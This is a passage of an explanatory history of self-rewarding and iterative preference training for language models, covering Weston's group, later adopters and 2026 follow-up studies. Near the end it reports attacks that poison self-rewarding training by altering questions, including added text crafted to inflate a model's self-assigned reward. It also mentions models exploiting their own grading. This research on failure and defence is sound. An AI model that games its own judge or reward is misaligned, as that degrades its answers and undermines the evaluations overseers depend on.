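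To address the weakness in mathematics, the group replaced the judge with problems whose answers were known. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), the model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. Each training pair combined a solution that reached the right answer, treated as the better one, with a solution that didn't. The method never checks the reasoning, so a solution that gets the right answer by luck counts as good.

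Pang and colleagues also changed the loss. They found that under plain DPO the correct solutions became less probable during training, as in the example above where *w* was −1 and *l* was −4. Their loss is

−log σ(β(*w* − *l*)) − α log *P* / *n*,

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, *n* is the solution's length in tokens, and α sets the weight of the new term. The first part is DPO, with the previous round's model as the reference. The second part grows whenever the correct solution becomes less probable, so the model can't reduce its loss just by making the wrong solution fall faster.

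Llama-2-70B-Chat started at 55.6% accuracy on GSM8K. One round with the new loss raised it to 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. Three more rounds raised it to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. The researchers tested whether more data alone explained the gains by running a single round with twice as many pairs, which reached only 74.8%. Fresh responses from the improved model therefore helped more than extra responses from the old one. Accuracy on the harder MATH test rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

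These gains in mathematics are much larger than those from self-rewarding, but they depend on an answer key, which most chatbot requests don't have. *LegalDrill* (2026), a later paper on legal reasoning in small models, cites Pang and colleagues first among five works suggesting that iterative DPO can improve reasoning.

### Training the judge as well

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) kept the self-grading and tried to improve it. They argued that the original loop trained the model to write but not to judge, so progress would soon stall or the model would learn to exploit its own grading. They had the same model play a third role, the meta-judge.

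In each round, the model writes seven responses to a prompt and grades each one 11 times. The researchers pick the response whose grades vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge then compares the judgments of that response two at a time, in both orders, and chooses the more accurate one each time. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and the researchers use DPO to train the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of responses. Only the first two of the four rounds included pairs of judgments.

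Wu and colleagues also dealt with length. They treated responses with similar scores as equally good, and chose the shortest response in the top group as the winner and the longest in the bottom group as the loser. In the example with A, B, C and D, suppose the top group covers the upper 40% of the range between the best and worst scores. Its cut-off is about 3.53, so D, at 3.67, would replace A as the winner if it were shorter.

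Four rounds of this training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length. Its average response length grew only from 1,899 to 2,003. SPPO, a method from other researchers, reached 38.8% from the same starting model, using an outside reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data. The self-trained judge was therefore at least competitive with one that had much more outside data.

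The meta-judge accounts for about a quarter of the gain, since ordinary self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%. GPT-4 also did the scoring here, as it had for most of the original results.

### Yuan, Pang and Xu

Yuan was Weston's doctoral student, unlike Bordes, Chopra and Chen. Yuan's home page, *Weizhe Yuan*, lists Kyunghyun Cho and Weston as advisers for an NYU doctorate that began in 2022, and a visiting post at Meta from September 2023. Pang's advisers at NYU were He He and Cho, while Weston mentored Pang at FAIR and sat on the thesis committee.

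In 2024 Pang, Roller, Weston and others published a study that used BlenderBot's public conversations to train a better chatbot. Training for longer conversations could make the bot more controversial or unfriendly, while training for positive reactions from users could make it less so.

After finishing the doctorate in 2024, Pang joined Meta's Llama team to work on post-training, bringing first-hand knowledge of these methods to the company's main model project. Pang has kept working on judges, and co-authored *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models to write a critique before giving a score. This made them 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language-model judges.

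According to dblp, Yuan, Xu and Weston went on to co-write *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* in November 2024 and a paper on selecting better training prompts in January 2025. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), with Xu as last author, returned to the problem of length in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, training models to keep to the length a user asks for.

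## Use and testing of the methods outside Weston's group, 2024 to 2026

Other developers have adopted the post-training loss of Pang and colleagues, which adds a term to DPO to keep good responses probable, and they credited Weston's group for it. The group's post-training work also includes the self-rewarding loop, in which a model grades its own responses. Other developers' models do this too, but the best-known ones are harder to connect to Weston because their developers credit other work or cite nothing.

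### The added loss term

Meta used the loss in Llama 3, its main open model of 2024, giving the extra term a weight of 0.2 and describing it as "similar to Pang et al." The term also helped keep the formatting of responses stable. Meta cited the earlier work, but that work came from the same company, and Pang joined the Llama team that year.

The rest of Llama 3's post-training looks like iterative DPO, but Meta credits its use of repeated rounds to Llama 2. In each of six rounds, people compared responses from recent models. A reward model trained on such comparisons picked the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt for fine-tuning, and DPO then used the newest human comparisons. Llama 3 is not a self-rewarding model, because people supplied the preferences. It did grade possible fine-tuning examples on a short scale, but only to filter them, and its grades often disagreed with the reward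 model's.

The clearest cited use outside Meta is a small judge model from Atla, a company that works on automated evaluation. For *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the company fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 577,000 examples from 16 public data sets. Each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same response, usually each with a written critique supporting it. Atla trained on these pairs with "the variant of DPO introduced in" Pang and colleagues' paper. Pang and colleagues had designed the loss for mathematics, where an answer key determined which responses were correct, so no judge was needed.

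Selene Mini scored 0.756 on average across three kinds of judging task, compared with 0.660 for the Llama model it started from and 0.743 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the loss, because Atla did not report a run without the extra term. Atla tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for that term and chose 1.

TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source library for post-training, has also offered the loss through a setting named rpo_alpha, which its documentation attributes to the same paper. The setting made the loss easy to try, but its availability doesn't show how many developers used it.

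### Models that judge their own responses

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, eleven months after *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. DeepSeek's report on the model has a section titled "Self-Rewarding". DeepSeek could often check answers in mathematics and code automatically. For more open-ended requests, it had V3 judge responses several times and used the votes as training feedback.

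DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses. V3 averaged 87.0 with a single judgment and 89.6 with a majority vote of six. The best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the comparison averaged 86.7 and 88.7. Voting helped most on reasoning, where V3's score rose from 84.3 to 89.2. DeepSeek says training on the feedback greatly improved V3 on subjective evaluations, but gives no figures for training without it.

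Although the names match, DeepSeek credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI for the approach and does not cite Yuan and colleagues' paper. Its researchers may well have known the paper, but the name alone doesn't show that they took the method from it.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes closer to Yuan's loop. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), training on open-ended requests works as follows:

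1. Moonshot first fine-tunes the model on preference data, so that it starts as a competent judge.
2. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
3. The model compares the responses in pairs against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and ranks them. Some rubrics express general values, some guard against tricks that earn reward without improving a response, and staff write others for particular kinds of request.
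4. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable.
5. Meanwhile, the model also works on tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the judge.

The last step is the main difference from Yuan's loop, in which the judge received no outside information after the first fine-tuning. Even Meta-Rewarding trained the judge only on the model's own evaluations of its judgments. Moonshot's approach relies on improvements in judging mathematics and code carrying over to requests such as creative writing. That is plausible, but the published results cover the whole training process and don't isolate this effect.

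The 92 references in Moonshot's Kimi K2 paper do not include Yuan's paper, Pang's paper or Constitutional AI, and the passage on self-critique cites no earlier work. Elsewhere, the paper cites two 2022 papers, by Huang and colleagues and by Zelikman and colleagues, on models that learn from their own filtered outputs. Kimi K2, like DeepSeek-V3, therefore resembles work from Weston's group without citing it, and the resemblance is closer than DeepSeek-V3's.

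Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose too little about their current training to confirm or rule out a link to Weston's methods. Anthropic also published Constitutional AI more than a year before Yuan's paper, so even proof that its models judge their own outputs would not be evidence of Weston's influence.

### Training practice in 2026

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, describe LLM-as-a-judge and synthetic training data as standard building blocks of frontier models. Weston has an obvious interest in that view, but DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports support it. The training algorithm has changed more than either of these. Llama 3 used repeated rounds of DPO, while DeepSeek and Moonshot used reinforcement learning. They scored answers with automatic checks where an answer is clearly right or wrong, and with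 a model judge elsewhere.

Much of the research in 2026 concerns how to make that judge more precise. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that search for evidence and write long reports. A language model scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion in a rubric. Half of the reward is the weighted average of these scores, scaled to between 0 and 1. For example, if three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0, the average is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 0.67. The other half of the reward depends on format, citations and use of the search tool.

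By August 2026 the field was large enough to have a survey, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which cites Kimi K2. These are research papers, so they are better evidence of what researchers are trying than of how companies train their largest models.

Papers in this literature still often cite Yuan's paper. One example is *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026), which is about reward models that write out their evaluations. But a judge with a rubric is a more general idea than a model that trains on its own grades, and the judge can be a separate model.

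### Extending the loop to mathematics

Academic researchers have used the self-rewarding loop and named it as their source. Mathematics was one of the loop's known weaknesses. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (March 2025), Shimao Zhang, Xiao Liu and colleagues had the judge compare individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers, then trained the model on pairs of better and worse steps.

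Scores on several mathematics tests reportedly rose over repeated rounds. Judging each step can show where a long solution goes wrong, which a single grade for the whole answer can't, but this depends on the model recognizing the bad line.

### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why a model can improve by rewarding itself, even though it gets no new information about what people want. The explanation is for a much simpler loop than Yuan's. In the paper's loop, the model never writes a judgment, and its reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that it already gives that response.

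Suppose the model gives three possible responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training puts equal weight on the reward and on staying close to the previous model. The ideal update squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, giving 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. A second round gives 86.6%, 11.2% and 2.2%. The most probable response becomes more probable each round, whether or not it is good.

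The main theorem concerns how often the model remains unsure of its favourite. After *T* rounds with *n* training examples each, it limits the share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

(1 / (γδ√*n*)) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T*−1)/2)].

Here *c* is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its most likely output on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely output and the second most likely. κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting probability of the most likely output, so if that probability is 1% on every prompt, κ₀ is 100.

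The theorem assumes that *c* and γ stay above zero and that the ideal updated model belongs to the family of models under study. It also requires β, which controls the penalty for drifting, to shrink at least as fast as 1/√*n*. Fu and colleagues prove a version for simple linear models but leave full Transformers to future work.

Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a weak start, because the second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But by their own definitions, extra rounds can at most halve the limit. Since *c* covers the starting model too, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/*c*, so the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that stays.

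More importantly, the theorem concerns only the model's confidence, so a model that was certain of its wrong answers would still satisfy it. The theorem may help explain why the loop stabilises, but the loop improves answers only if the answers the model favours are mostly good to begin with.

### When the judge gets worse

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured whether models judged their own answers correctly. They tested Yuan's method and CREAM, a later variant that considers whether rankings agree from one round to the next. The four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and safety. The researchers checked the models' verdicts against GPT-5's grades of the answers.

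Zhu and colleagues attacked the training by changing only the questions. One attack began with questions on which the model's verdicts differed most from GPT-5's. The other added to each question a short opening text written by a model that had learned to raise the self-awarded score without changing GPT-5's score.

After three rounds of Yuan's method on safety questions, the smallest model's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 39.9% under the first attack and 32.1% under the second. Ordinary training also reduced it to 45.4%, so the attacks caused only part of the decline. The three stronger models improved in ordinary training but could still lose much of their quality under attack.

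In another experiment, the researchers deliberately reversed some of the correct verdicts of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answer quality started at 89.9%.

| Verdicts that agreed with GPT-5 at the start | Answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts reversed) | 92.2% |
| 80.6% | 90.2% |
| 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 17.0% | 11.6% |

A fairly small drop in the judge's accuracy was enough to turn improvement into decline. The threshold varied between models, so 80% is not a general rule.

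Wrong verdicts do harm in any kind of preference training, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed judge to measure how much the loop added. Both versions had the same first round. When initial agreement was 72.1%, quality then fell by another 12.8 points with the changing judge but only 0.1 points with the fixed one. When initial agreement was 17.0%, quality fell by another 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the fixed one.

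This is the most direct evidence against letting the judge change, the central choice in Yuan's method. Yuan and colleagues made that choice because they thought a fixed judge would hold the model back. Zhu and colleagues found that a changing judge can also compound its own mistakes, since the same parameters produce both the answers and the grades. However, Zhu's models were much smaller than Yuan's 70-billion-parameter model, and GPT-5 is itself an imperfect judge.

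Their remedy limits how much each training update can alter the judge. Before each round, they use 16 sample answers to find the directions of parameter change that most directly affect the judge's verdicts. They then halve the part of each update that lies along those directions. In a model with two parameters, where only the first affected the verdicts, an update of (3, 4) would become (1.5, 4).

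When Yuan's method was under attack, the remedy raised final answer quality by 2.9 to 34.5 points. In ordinary training, it lowered the scores of the three stronger models by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. It raised the smallest model's score from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the 88.6% that model had before any self-rewarding.

### Weston's argument for co-improvement

By December 2025, Weston had also argued against relying on AI alone to improve AI. His position paper with Jakob Foerster, who was also at FAIR, lists Self-Rewarding and Constitutional AI as forms of self-improvement. It describes the reliability of a model's own judgments and their alignment with human values as unsolved problems. Zhu's experiments later measured that reliability.

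Weston and Foerster recommend "co-improvement", in which people and AI do AI research together, as a faster and safer route to superintelligence. Advances such as RLHF took researchers a great deal of work and many dead ends, and they argue that people and AI, who are currently good at different things, should find the next advance sooner together than an immature AI would alone. They expect co-improvement to be safer because people who take part at every step have more chances to correct the system's goals.

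In response to the objection that researchers already use AI to write code and papers, Weston and Foerster argue that AI skills improve more when developers aim for them, as happened with coding. They want benchmarks and training data for the rest of research too, including choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors.

They offer no experiment to support the claim about speed, and it may hold only for a while. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and they still foresee a system that can improve itself as the end result. Once people slow the research down, a laboratory would have to choose between speed and human involvement, and co-improvement would no longer offer both.

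Weston and Foerster say in the paper that some forms of self-improvement have already brought large gains, so they are not rejecting the earlier work. Six months later, Weston was last author of *Autodata*, about AI agents that build training data. In the self-rewarding loop of 2024, people provided the first examples and the model then continued without them, but in co-improvement people would keep helping to choose the goals, design the tests and check the results.
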